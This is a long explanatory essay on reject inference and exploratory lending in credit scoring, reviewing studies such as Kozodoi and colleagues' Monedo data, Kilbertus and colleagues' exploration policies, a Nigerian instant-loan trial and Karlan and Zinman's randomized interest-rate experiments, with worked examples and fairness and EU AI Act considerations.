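Monedo, an online lender, made small loans to customers in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Kozodoi and colleagues, three of whom worked there at the time, had its records on 39,579 accepts and 18,047 rejects, with 2,409 features each. They also had 1,967 loans that Monedo had approved at random, without scoring the applicants. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind for at least three consecutive months. Of the accepts, 39% were bad, compared with 66% of the random sample.

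The two rates also allow a rough estimate of the default rate among rejects. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If accepts made up that share of the random sample and defaulted at 39%, then between 73% and 84% of the rejects would have defaulted.

For each method, the researchers corrected the training data, fitted boosted decision trees (with a few exceptions, such as the bivariate probit), and tested the resulting model on the random sample. The bad rate in the table is averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%, as in their simulation of repeated lending.

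| Method | AUC | Bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all rejects as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Two-step Heckman correction | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

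Labelling every reject as bad hurt performance the most, even though the label was probably right for about three-quarters of them or more. A ninth method, a neural network that transforms the features so that accepts look more like the whole population, did almost as badly. Kozodoi and colleagues ranked the methods on four measures, and only four methods had a better average rank than ignoring rejects: the two-step correction, parceling, reweighting and their own bias-aware self-learning.

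The hard cutoff raised the AUC by 0.005 but also raised the bad rate by 0.7 points. It improved the ranking of applicants overall but worsened it among the safest ones, whom the lender would approve, so neither measure is enough on its own.

Parceling worked better with a factor of 1 than with 2 or 3. A factor of 1 assumes that rejects are no riskier than accepts with the same score. Monedo's approval process was fully automated, so its outcomes were probably close to missing at random, which is consistent with that assumption.

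Ordinary self-training left the bad rate at 23.9%, no better than ignoring rejects. Bias-aware self-learning adds several safeguards, and the largest single improvement, to 23.1%, came from filtering the rejects before labelling them. Yet at the chosen settings, the filter removed only the 1% of rejects least like the accepts. The method then labelled about 160 rejects in its first round and ran for at most five rounds, while the real training data had about 30,000 loans. Perhaps a few well-chosen cases can lower the bad rate this much, but the result is surprising enough that somebody should repeat the test with another lender.

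### What the gain is worth

Kozodoi and colleagues convert the bad rates into money using assumptions from the American small-loan market: an average loan of $375, interest of 17.33% on the loan, and a lender that recovers half of what a defaulter owes. A borrower then owes $440, and each default costs the lender $220. Compared with ignoring rejects, bias-aware self-learning avoids 1.77 defaults per 100 loans and saves $3.89 a loan. Compared with reweighting, it avoids 1.35 defaults per 100 loans and saves $2.97 a loan, which is the figure the researchers report.

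By the same calculation, a lender that ignores rejects earns about $12.50 a loan before running costs, so the gain is close to a third of its profit. A small improvement in ranking is valuable because so many loans default and the margin is thin. At the example lender's prices, the same drop in the bad rate would be worth $1.77 a loan.

The researchers found larger gains when the model used more than 2,000 features and only modest ones with the short feature lists that traditional banks use. In their simulation of repeated lending, the method recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost by training only on approved applicants. It helped when the lender approved fewer than 20% of applicants, in a population where 30% would repay.

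### Chance or a modest gain

*Reject Inference*, a 2025 conference abstract from Edinburgh, says some researchers believe any benefit from reject inference is pure chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate improvements. The *Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* calls the practical benefits questionable.

Tests with known outcomes suggest that most reject inference methods help little or do harm. Reweighting made results worse in the British data and raised AUC by 0.006 at Monedo. The bivariate probit made no difference in the British data and did considerable harm at Monedo. Both methods' results fit the theory, since Ehrhardt and colleagues showed that a correctly specified logistic regression gains nothing from rejected applications when outcomes are missing at random.

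Gains of 0.005 or 0.006 are also smaller than the sampling error, since an AUC of 0.80 measured on 1,967 test applicants has a standard error of about 0.01. Kozodoi and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.001, but they calculated these over 100 runs that reused the same applicants. More runs give a more precise average for those applicants but don't show how the model would perform on others. The study's significance tests have the same weakness.

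Bias-aware self-learning's lead of 0.018 in AUC is harder to attribute to chance. All the methods were tested on the same applicants, so much of the sampling error cancels out in the comparison, and this method came first on all four measures. Boosted trees also lack the protection that theory gives logistic regression. However, the researchers invented and tuned the method themselves, and two-thirds of applicants in the portfolio default, unlike at an ordinary bank. This selective method probably brought a modest, real gain at one unusual lender, while the gains claimed for standard methods could easily be chance.

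### Testing a model with simulated outcomes

Rejected applications may be more useful for judging a model than for training it. Kozodoi and colleagues also use the simulated outcomes behind their early-stopping rule to estimate how any model would perform on all applicants. They call this Bayesian evaluation, and it works as follows:

1. Put together a test set of accepts and rejects from the same period, in the proportions in which they applied.
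2. Give each reject a prior, meaning a probability of default assumed in advance. This usually comes from the score that the lender used to make the decision.
3. Draw an outcome for each reject at random. Someone with a prior of 70% becomes a defaulter in about seven draws out of ten.
4. Compute the measure, such as the AUC, on the real outcomes of the accepts and the drawn outcomes of the rejects together.
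5. Repeat the draws and average the results until the average stops changing.

The lender could estimate a bad rate without the draws by adding up the probabilities. The draws matter for the AUC, which compares every defaulter with every repayer and so requires a definite outcome for each person.

At Monedo, the researchers could check the estimates against the random sample. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each method for estimating a model's true performance.

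| Way of estimating | Error in AUC | Error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Reweighted accepts | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.011 | 0.013 |

An error of 0.12 is large, since the best method in the training test gained only 0.018. If a lender measured AUC on the applicants it accepted, the error would be several times as large as the differences it was trying to detect.

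The researchers also simulated a lender that uses each estimate to choose the approval rate, between 10% and 50%, that maximizes profit. Bayesian evaluation raised profit by up to 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. They also report a gain of $29.27 a loan, which can't be right if 5.67 cents is the maximum. Even the lower figure is well above the gain from better training. This agrees with the British data, where most of the loss came from a badly placed cutoff. In both cases, the lender's main problem was not knowing how risky its applicants were as a whole.

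The estimate is only as accurate as the prior. Suppose the example lender wants to estimate the bad rate if it approved all 1,000 applicants. Of its 800 long-file borrowers, 80 defaulted, and its model gives the 200 short-file rejects a 20% risk of default. The draws produce 40 short-file defaults on average, so the estimated bad rate is 12%. The true rate is 10%, which the lender would have estimated correctly by ignoring the rejects. The draws also imply that lending to short-file applicants loses $5 a loan, so the lender keeps rejecting them.

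Measures of ranking, such as AUC, have a related problem. If the lender infers the rejects' outcomes from an old model's scores, a new model's AUC rises the more closely its ranking of the rejects matches the old model's. A new model that correctly identified good risks the old one had missed would get a lower AUC.

Kozodoi and colleagues used their simulation to test how much Bayesian evaluation depends on the prior. They flipped some of the rejects' assumed outcomes at random and shifted the probabilities up or down. Bayesian evaluation still beat testing on accepts alone, even when these changes made the prior much less accurate. But a wrong belief about one group does not cancel out the way random errors tend to. In the same simulation, with the prior unaltered, the method cut the typical error in AUC from 0.22 to 0.10, a much smaller reduction than at Monedo. An old score therefore works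 better as a prior in some cases than in others, and a lender without a random sample cannot check how well it works.

Monedo's file holds twice as many accepted applicants as rejected ones, although Monedo accepted at most 40% of applicants. Pooling the two groups as they stand would therefore produce a test group much safer than the people who applied.

### Accuracy against including rejects

In a further simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues compared versions of their method that labelled different shares of the rejects. Labelling all of them made the training data match the applicant population almost exactly, but wrong labels made the model less accurate. On most measures, the best models used only about 9% of the rejects, even though their training data were still clearly biased.

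Ribeiro and Raimundo report a different trade-off, between the AUC and a measure called kickout that the 2019 paper by Kozodoi and colleagues introduced. Kickout looks at the people whom a model approves without reject inference and asks which of them it drops once rejects are in the data and compete for the same places. Dropping defaulters raises the figure and dropping repayers lowers it. With *K* for the number dropped, *S* for the number of defaulters approved at first, and *p* for their share of the first approvals, it is

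[*K*(defaulters) / *p* − *K*(repayers) / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [*S* / *p*].

Suppose a model approves 100 people, 10 of whom default. If the new model drops 20 of the 100, including 6 defaulters, it drops 60% of the defaulters and 15.6% of the people who repaid. Kickout is the difference between those shares, or 0.44. Dropping 20 people at random would give about zero, and dropping only the 10 defaulters would give 1. Because the result varies with the approval rate, Ribeiro and Raimundo average it over rates from 1% to 100%.

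*Balancing Performance and Inclusion* tests its reject inference method on data from two lenders, LendingClub and Home Credit. The method beat other reject inference methods on kickout while staying competitive on AUC in most experiments, but methods that did better on one measure tended to do worse on the other. The paper calls this trade-off fundamental and presents its method as a way to make credit decisions more inclusive.

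Kickout doesn't measure inclusion, however, because it counts only people with known outcomes. It shows who leaves the approved group but not how their replacements would have repaid. If 20 rejected applicants took the 20 free places in the example and 15 of them defaulted, defaults would rise from 10 to 19, but kickout would still be 0.44. The AUC in these experiments covers only accepted applicants, so a trade-off between the two metrics can't show whether a method serves rejected applicants better.

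Another flaw in LendingClub's files, Mansouri points out, is that they record accepts and rejects differently. Rejected applications list a credit score, while issued loans list the midpoint of a score range. Rejected applications show the amount requested, but the credit department may have reduced the amount shown on an issued loan. A model trained on both could learn to tell accepts from rejects by these recording differences.

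### Gaps between groups

Women's World Banking argues in *Beyond Biases* that reject inference can identify creditworthy people among rejected applicants, and that lenders can add it without rebuilding their existing credit models. The Edinburgh abstract, *Reject Inference*, raises the concern that if a protected group is overrepresented among rejected applicants, and the refusals were partly unfair, a method that learns from those refusals might amplify the unfairness.

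Whether reject inference keeps a group shut out depends on whether the guessed outcomes are more favorable to the group than the old decisions were. For the example lender, labelling all the short-file rejects as defaulters keeps them shut out. Parceling lets them in if the lender assumes that they default at 1.2 times the long-file rate, but not if it assumes twice the long-file rate.

The effect is as hard to measure as it is to predict. A common fairness test compares the share of creditworthy people a lender approves in each group. Suppose the lender approved 100 of the 200 short-file applicants, saw 90 of them repay, and labelled the 100 it rejected as defaulters. By its own records, it approved all 90 creditworthy people with short files, just as it approved every creditworthy person with a long one. In fact, 180 of the short-file applicants were creditworthy and it approved only half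 of them, but its labels hide the 90 it wrongly rejected.

The Edinburgh abstract proposes to compare several standard methods on LendingClub data. It describes the fairness it measures as "inferred", so the comparison will face this difficulty. A planned follow-up will use a lender's own data, which includes a true sensitive attribute. Comparing approval rates between groups avoids the difficulty because it needs no outcomes, but it can't separate fair refusals from unfair ones. Monedo's random sample contains real outcomes for people a model would refuse, so it could support a proper test, but Kozodoi and colleagues report results only for applicants as a whole.

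## Approving some applicants the model would reject

Kozodoi and colleagues could check their methods against real outcomes because Monedo had lent to 1,967 people without scoring them. Researchers call this exploration: a lender approves some applicants its model would reject, to find out whether they repay. This gives the lender actual repayment labels, which reject inference can only estimate, but the lender bears any losses on the extra loans.

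### What a label costs

Suppose the example lender, which refuses all 200 of its short-file applicants, picks ten of them at random each month and lends to them on its usual terms. If 90% of the group would repay, then in an average month nine repayments bring in $135 and one default costs $85, so the lender earns $50 on the ten loans. If 80% would repay, it loses $50 in an average month.

The lender needs about 100 loans to begin telling these two cases apart. Suppose it admits the whole group if at least 85 of the 100 borrowers repay. It then has a 4% chance of wrongly refusing a group with a 90% repayment rate, as worked out earlier, and about a 13% chance of wrongly admitting a group with an 80% rate. With 200 loans, the chance of wrongly admitting the 80% group also falls to about 4%.

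If the lender makes ten of these loans a month and waits a year to see whether each one defaults, it will learn the last of the 100 outcomes about 21 months after it starts.

Even so, the test pays for itself over the following year if the lender thinks there is at least a 15% chance that the group repays at 90%. If the group repays at 90%, the 100 loans earn $500, and admitting the group afterwards earns $1,000 a month. If it repays at 80%, the loans lose $500, and the 13% chance of wrongly admitting the group adds an expected loss of about $1,600 over that year.

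Exploration costs far more when most of the refused applicants really are bad risks. Two-thirds of the loans in Monedo's random sample went bad. At the example lender's prices, such a sample would lose $51 a loan, or about $100,000 in total. A lender therefore has good reason to choose carefully which refused applicants to try and when to stop.

### Why a fixed cutoff can stay wrong

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) analyses a lender that learns only from the applicants it approves and, like the example lender, has a break-even repayment rate.

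A lender's current rule may always refuse a group that would be profitable. Two new rules that differ only in how they treat this group then earn the same on the lender's past loans, because none of those loans went to the group. One of the new rules is better, but the lender can't tell which from this data. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a rule that refuses the group can therefore tie for the best result on the lender's data. They don't prove that a lender will always choose that rule, since a model may happen to extrapolate correctly.

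They illustrate the problem with American credit scores from 300 to 820. A new bank needs 70% of its loans to be repaid, and it starts by lending only above a fixed cutoff. It then fits a logistic regression to the outcomes and lends to everyone whose predicted chance of repayment is above 70%. The researchers drew 10,000 scores for each starting cutoff, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the results. Cutoffs of 650 or higher led to nearly useless rules, while lower ones could lead to nearly optimal rules.

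Repeated retraining can also fail to correct a lender that starts out too strict. If each new rule refuses everyone the old one refused, the lender can never reach the best rule. Some learning methods, including boosted trees, change their decisions only in response to errors on the training data, so they keep refusing everyone they refused before when the model makes no errors on the approved loans. That is an extreme condition for lending, where some borrowers always default unexpectedly.

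A lender can avoid the feedback loop by giving every kind of applicant some chance of approval. Its loan outcomes then cover every kind of applicant, so it can reweight them to estimate what any other approval rule would earn. The chance can be small, and the selection needn't be random, since approving every hundredth applicant the model would reject could serve the same purpose.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose a "semi-logistic" policy, which approves everyone the model expects to be profitable. Below the cutoff, where the score *s* is negative, it approves applicants with probability 1/(1 + e^−*s*). An applicant just under the cutoff has nearly a 50% chance of approval, one at −1 has 27%, and one at −3 has 5%. After each round, the lender updates the score's weights using the weighted outcomes of its loans.

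One experiment used records of criminal defendants in Florida, with release standing in for the loan and rearrest for the default. The fixed-cutoff rule did slightly better at first. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, the exploring rules, which approve some applicants the model would reject, had earned more in total, even counting their losses while learning. The results assume the records are complete, although courts' past decisions probably shaped them too.

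Because of the weights, a borrower whom the lender approved with a 1% probability counts as 100 applicants, so a single unexpected default can change the next model substantially. A low exploration rate therefore saves money on loans but makes the resulting estimates noisier.

### When to stop testing

A lender can also treat exploration as an investment and decide how long to continue it. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, works this out for a group of applicants who all look the same to the lender. The lender starts with a belief about the group's repayment rate, expressed as a number of past loans *n* and the share repaid, and updates it after each outcome. The lender values future profit slightly less than present profit.

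The best rule is to accept a group when its estimated repayment rate is above a cutoff that depends on *n*. When the lender has seen few outcomes, the cutoff is below the break-even rate, because the estimate could easily be wrong and the lender would keep profiting from a good group after discovering it. As outcomes accumulate, the cutoff rises towards the break-even rate.

Suppose the example lender's evidence on short-file applicants amounts to five loans, four of them repaid. The estimated repayment rate is 80%, so the next loan has an expected loss of $5. But if the next two borrowers both repay, which has a two-thirds chance, the estimate rises to 6 out of 7, or 86%, and further lending looks profitable. If each applicant's profit counts 1% less than the one before, a plan to lend to two more people and continue only if both repay is worth about $40. If the lender instead had 800 repayments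 in 1,000 loans, the estimate would also be 80%, but it would take 334 repayments in a row to raise it to 85%, so the lender should stop.

Wei's rule needs no randomness. Once it stops approving a group, it never starts again, because refusals bring no new information. A lender that follows the rule perfectly will sometimes permanently exclude a creditworthy group after an unlucky start, because the expected profit from further testing is then too small. The lender's interests differ from the applicants', because a wrong refusal harms the group more than the lender.

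The answer changes if the lender cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future, because any finite cost of testing then becomes negligible. Wei proves that the best rules in this case always accept with some positive probability, which agrees with the advice from Kilbertus and colleagues. How much a lender should explore depends partly on how patient it is.

Because applicants differ in practice, *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the approach by running a separate rule for each combination of features when there are few combinations. When there are many, the method estimates the repayment rate with a classifier and refits the classifier on resampled data to gauge how much evidence supports the estimate. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the rule for few combinations beat the alternatives without any tuning.

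### Optimistic pseudo-labels

Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, offer a method for neural networks, whose uncertainty is hard to measure. For each applicant the model would refuse, the method checks whether the model would change its prediction if it had already seen that applicant repay. If so, the evidence against the applicant is weak, and the lender makes the loan. The algorithm, called PLOT, works as follows:

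1. In the first round, approve everyone.
2. In each later round, fit an ordinary model to the outcomes of all loans so far.
3. Find the new applicants whom this model would refuse, and select each of them with a set probability.
4. Add the selected applicants to the training data as if they had repaid, with a chosen weight, and fit a second model.
5. Approve every new applicant whom the second model rates above break-even.
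6. Discard the invented repayments and store the real outcomes of the approved loans.

PLOT's invented labels resemble those of reject inference, but PLOT keeps them only until the lending decision. If it wrongly labels a group of applicants as repayers, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and changes its estimate.

Suppose the example lender has made 20 short-file loans, of which 16 were repaid, and its model estimates the group's repayment rate from these alone. One invented repayment raises the estimate from 80% to 81%, but the lender needs 85%, which takes seven. If seven or more of the month's 200 short-file applicants enter step 4 with full weight, the second model approves all 200, because it can't tell them apart. If 160 of them repay, it will then take 74 invented repayments to pass 85%, so the optimism has less effect as real loan outcomes accumulate.

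Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the lender sees each outcome immediately, and they point to other research on delayed outcomes. If outcomes took a year, the lender in this example could keep approving all 200 applicants every month and, if the group repaid at 80%, lose about $12,000 before the first real labels arrived. A lender using the method would need to cap the number of extra loans.

The method comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the profit a lender gives up compared with one that knew everybody's true chance of repaying. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the total regret is at most about

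ln(1/*δ*) / (*τ* × *p*),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here *τ* is the smallest distance between any applicant's true score and the break-even point, and *p* depends on how applicants are spread over the features. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues showed that the regret of a lender without exploration can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

The guarantee has demanding conditions:

- Similar applicants must have similar chances of repaying, and the network must be able to represent the true chances.
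- Applicants must arrive independently from an unchanging population.
- No applicant may be close to break-even. As *τ* shrinks towards zero, the bound grows without limit, and lenders always have some borderline applicants.
- The lender must consider every refused applicant, one at a time, and must set the weights using *τ*, which it doesn't know. Pacchiano and colleagues say that standard methods can get around this at the price of a slightly weaker bound.

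The tests of PLOT ran for 2,000 rounds of 32 cases each, but none of the three datasets contained loans. The tasks were to identify people with incomes above $50,000, customers who responded to a bank's marketing, and images of the digit 5. PLOT matched or beat three alternatives: no exploration, random exploration and a method based on estimated uncertainty. Among cases the ordinary model would have rejected, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept a good one as a bad one. The tests used a fixed weight instead of the settings in the theorem, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover them.

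### Which refused applicants get a loan

Lenders can spread exploratory loans evenly across the applicants they would otherwise reject, concentrate them on applicants just past the cutoff, or favor the kinds of applicants they have the least data on. To compare these options, suppose the example lender also receives 100 applications a month from people with a recent bankruptcy. Of its 500 past loans to such people, 40% defaulted, so each new loan would lose $25 on average. It estimates the short-file applicants' default risk at 20%, but from only 20 loans.

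| Approach | Short-file loans a month | Bankruptcy loans a month | Result if short-file applicants repay at 90% | Result if they repay at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all refused applicants, at random | 10 | 5 | −$75 | −$175 |
| 5% of those with predicted risk of 15% to 18% | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5% of those with predicted risk of 15% to 25% | 10 | 0 | $50 | −$50 |
| Ten loans where the evidence is thinnest | 10 | 0 | $50 | −$50 |

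Uniform random approval gives every refused applicant the same chance of a loan, including people the model is badly wrong about, but it spends money relearning what the lender already knows about bankruptcies. Its big advantage is that the loans form a fair sample of the refused applicants. The lender can combine them with its ordinary loans to test any later model, and the test is valid even if loan officers relied on unrecorded impressions in the past. Chien and colleagues found that randomly approving just 1% of refused applicants let a shut-out group back in, though slowly.

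Approving applicants just below the cutoff costs less than approving those far below it, because they are only slightly unprofitable on the model's estimates. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) propose a method in which the lender explores by approving some applicants below the cutoff, but none below a minimum score. The lender can explore less often as its estimates improve. They prove that the method corrects the lender's initial errors if each group's scores have a single peak, and in their experiments it cost less than exploration without a minimum score.

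The minimum score matters a great deal for groups that the lender has shut out. If the example lender stops at 18% risk, it never tests a short-file applicant. A redlined neighbourhood would fare even worse, because the model may score its residents far below any sensible minimum. Exploration near the cutoff can therefore miss the model's largest errors, though it corrects small ones well.

Lending where the evidence is thinnest would reach both groups, but a lender could instead approve only applicants whose loans have a reasonable chance of being profitable. The short-file estimate has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the true risk could easily be below 15%. The bankruptcy estimate has a standard error of 2 points, which leaves almost no chance that those loans are profitable. Wei's rule and PLOT both work roughly this way. The approach needs an accurate measure of uncertainty,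 however, and a flexible model can report little uncertainty about people unlike anyone in its data. Because it favors some applicants over others, the resulting loans are also a worse test sample than uniform random approvals, unless the lender records each applicant's chance of approval.

Insurers face a similar choice when they decide which claims to investigate for fraud, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent only by investigating it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims with the highest predicted risk can leave the insurer's estimates wrong, no matter how long the insurer continues. The paper proposes a randomized version that still favours the most suspicious claims. A lender could likewise approve a small uniform random sample of applicants to check its whole model, and make a larger number of loans where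 it has little evidence.

### A trial of automatic approval in Nigeria

*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes an unusually large experiment of this kind by a Nigerian company that lends through a smartphone app. The company took a random 8% of the people who installed the app between August 2019 and February 2020, 46,937 in all. It approved half of them whatever their credit score, unless their application raised a fraud warning. The other half needed a score above the usual minimum. First loans ranged from about $3 to $36 and were due after 28 days, typically at 15% to 22% interest a month. Customers who repaid could borrow more, and those who defaulted could not borrow again.

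The researchers wanted to know what the loans did for borrowers, so they surveyed people by phone about three months later. Among those whom the company would normally have refused, automatic approval had these effects:

- They borrowed about $30 more from the company, and the share with a loan from any source rose by 37 percentage points.
- They borrowed less from friends and family.
- Their score on an index of well-being rose by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because they reported fewer symptoms of depression.
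- Their income, spending and ability to cope with financial shocks showed no significant change.

Offering people a larger first loan had no significant effect on well-being. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), reaches the same conclusions about well-being.

The well-being effect is large for such small loans, and there are reasons for caution. The final sample of 1,618 people is about 3% of those in the experiment, because most never answered the survey invitation. The researchers also dropped people without a credit score, who made up 31% of those surveyed in the automatic-approval half but only 13% in the other half. They reweighted the sample and found few differences between the halves in age, education and similar traits, but the people missing from the sample may have differed in other ways. Borrowers had not yet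 repaid 46% of the money when they were surveyed, so many answered before they had borne the full cost of the loan.

A lender deciding whether to explore would want to know how the applicants it normally refuses repaid. Björkegren and colleagues report defaults only for the survey sample as a whole, where 7% of loans defaulted and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) uses the same data to estimate profit (money repaid minus money lent) at each credit score. Estimated profit rose with the score and was negative at the lowest scores. The score therefore seems to have been informative, and refusing the lowest-scoring applicants probably made sense for the company.

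Those same applicants gained the most in well-being. The paper estimates that choosing borrowers partly for how much they are expected to benefit would raise the average gain in well-being by 11% if the lender gave up 0.1% of profit, and by 61% if it gave up 1%. These figures come from one lender, a small sample and a three-month follow-up, but they show that exploration can benefit borrowers even when it loses the lender money.

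Some other lenders have approved applicants at random. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice: Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) describes an experiment in which First Macro Bank used credit scores to randomly assign small individual loans. In another experiment, a South African lender approved randomly chosen applicants whom it had narrowly refused. Both experiments were designed to measure the effect of credit on borrowers. Such trials could be more useful if lenders also published repayment rates by score for the people they would normally have refused.

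### Harm to borrowers

The first objection to exploration is that it harms some borrowers. If the example lender makes 100 test loans to the short-file group and 80% are repaid, 20 people will have a default on their credit record, which may make their next loan harder to get. The lender expected some of these defaults when it approved the loans. Even if the loans help borrowers on average, as in Nigeria, they can still harm the minority who default.

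One way to limit the losses is to make the test loans small. If the example lender lent $20 instead of $100 on the same terms, it would lose $10 a month instead of $50 on ten loans to a group that repays at 80%, and each defaulter would owe a fifth as much. However, small loans give noisier labels, because someone who can repay $20 may still default on $100. Yang and colleagues, who call such loans intermediate actions, find that full-sized test loans correct the model faster but, under certain conditions, cost more.

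The Nigerian company applies a version of this idea when it raises the limit after each repayment, and theory gives the practice some support. *Optimal Information Acquisition Strategies* (2024) studies an online lender that learns by changing the size of its loans. A lender that can't choose its interest rate does best with a series of experiments, each informed by the last. If it also sets the rate, a single large experiment can be better, depending on how borrowers respond to the rate.

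The lender can also limit the harm a default does to the borrower, for instance by charging no late fees, as in Nigeria, or by not reporting defaults on test loans to credit bureaus. But not reporting these defaults would keep other lenders from learning from them.

Refusal can cause harm too, because refused applicants miss a chance to build a credit record. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates lending in which an applicant's credit score rises by one after a repayment, falls by one after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. Refused applicants in the simulation can neither show that they are creditworthy nor improve their score. The paper reports that a learning method designed for missing labels could, once tuned, improve long-run fairness between groups.

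### Unequal treatment and explanations

Random approval also treats identical applicants differently. Of 200 people with the same file, ten get a loan and 190 don't. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that randomizing can be wasteful and open to challenge, particularly when it denies loans to people the model predicts will repay. Their semi-logistic policy approves everyone above the cutoff and randomizes only below it, so nobody loses a loan because of the lottery. The 190 are no worse off than under the old rule, when the lender refused all 200. The objection to unequal treatment is stronger if the lender raises other customers' prices to pay for the test, or if it chooses whom to test by a trait that discrimination law protects.

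Repeat applications can also distort a lottery's odds. Someone with a 5% chance of approval each time who applies every month for a year has a 46% chance of being approved at least once. Unless the lender fixed each person's draw for some period, the lottery would favour people who reapply, and the sample would no longer represent the lender's applicants.

Lenders must also explain refusals. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people whose credit is assessed automatically can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to them. A simple lottery is compatible with both. The lender can tell applicants which features put them past the cutoff and that it approves a small share of such applicants by chance. Advice on how to qualify also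 stays accurate, because anyone who gets under the cutoff is sure of a loan.

PLOT's decisions would be harder to explain than a lottery's. Whether it approves someone depends on a temporary model trained partly on invented repayments, and on who else applied in the same round. Two people with the same file could get different answers on different days for reasons neither could act on. This is a practical reason to choose a lottery with known odds, even if a more sophisticated method would waste fewer loans.

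### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning once on the market or in service must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

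Few lenders may fall under that rule, since none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops let its models keep learning on their own. Article 10 applies more widely because it covers the data used to train any high-risk system. It requires developers to examine those data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and to identify gaps in the data and ways to address them. Training data drawn only from approved loans have such a gap. The Act doesn't require lenders to approve anyone they would otherwise refuse, but approving a small random sample of those applicants would give a bank direct evidence about what its training data leave out.

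These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems of this kind, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. If a bank counts defaults over 12 months, it will have full outcomes by that date only for loans it approved before December 2026.

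## How a lending decision changes borrowers and applicants

A lender that approved every applicant would know whether each one repaid, but its records would still partly reflect its own decisions. The price it charges affects whether people repay, and a loan can help someone keep a job or push them into arrears. Applicants may also behave differently once they know what lenders look at. Theorists often represent all these responses with one function, the distribution map, which takes a model and gives the distribution of data that results from using it. The responses differ in size and sometimes in direction, so measuring them takes separate experiments.

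### Why expensive loans default more

Many lenders charge higher interest rates to borrowers they predict are riskier. One large South African lender of small cash loans charged returning customers between 7.75% and 11.75% a month, depending on their risk category, and calculated the interest on the original balance. On a four-month loan of 1,000 rand (about $150), a low-risk customer owed 327.50 rand a month and a high-risk customer owed 367.50 rand, or 12% more.

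Heavier payments can cause default because the borrower runs out of money. They can also make the borrower less motivated to find the money, since more of it goes to the lender. Economists call this second effect moral hazard, a change in behaviour that the loan's terms cause and the lender can't observe.

A high rate also changes who borrows. People with cheaper offers turn the loan down, while people who doubt they will repay have less reason to care about the rate. Economists call this adverse selection when the people who accept are riskier in ways the lender can't see.

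Suppose the example lender's short-file borrowers default 10% of the time at its usual price and 16% at a higher one. To find out why, the lender advertises each price to a randomly chosen group of people. It then surprises some who accepted the higher price by charging them the usual one.

| Price advertised | Price charged | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | 16% |
| Higher | Usual | 12% |
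| Usual | Usual | 10% |

Charging the higher price to people who had accepted it raised their default rate from 12% to 16%. Among people who all paid the usual price, those who had been willing to pay more defaulted two percentage points more often, so that gap comes from who accepted the higher price. The lender could remove the four-point increase by cutting the price for its existing borrowers, but this would not remove the two-point gap.

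### Randomized interest rates

*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports an experiment with a South African lender. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these, 5,028 applied and the lender approved 4,348. A computer revealed the actual rate only after the loan officer had approved the loan and set its maximum size. For 41% of customers, the actual rate was lower than the rate in the letter. The lender also told a random 47% that they would keep their low rate on any loans over the next year if they repaid on time.

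The table shows estimated effects on two measures of default, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Change | Share of debt past due (average 9%) | Share of loans in collection (average 12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised rate 1 point a month higher | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.7 (0.5) |
| Actual rate 1 point a month higher | +0.5 (0.3) | +0.1 (0.5) |
| Promise of the low rate on future loans | −1.9 (1.0) | −2.5 (1.2) |

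The clearest result is that the promise about future loans cut default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure, without changing the current payments. Borrowers therefore had some control over whether they repaid. Lenders often offer better terms to customers they trust, so predicting that a borrower is low-risk can make that borrower more likely to repay.

The effect of the current rate is weaker, and Karlan and Zinman could not clearly distinguish it from zero. In their 2007 working paper on the same experiment, they suggest that two effects may offset each other. A lower rate makes the loan easier to repay, but a borrower with several debts may pay the most expensive first and fall behind on the cheaper loan.

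These estimates also give a rough idea of how far the lender's pricing made its own predictions come true. In the experiment, high-risk customers paid about 2 points a month more in interest than low-risk ones, and the share of their debt past due was 9 points higher. If each extra point of interest raises the past-due share by half a point, the higher price accounts for about one of those nine points, or a little over two at the upper end of the margin of error. Pricing therefore helped make this lender's predictions come true, but most of the difference between the risk groups had other causes.

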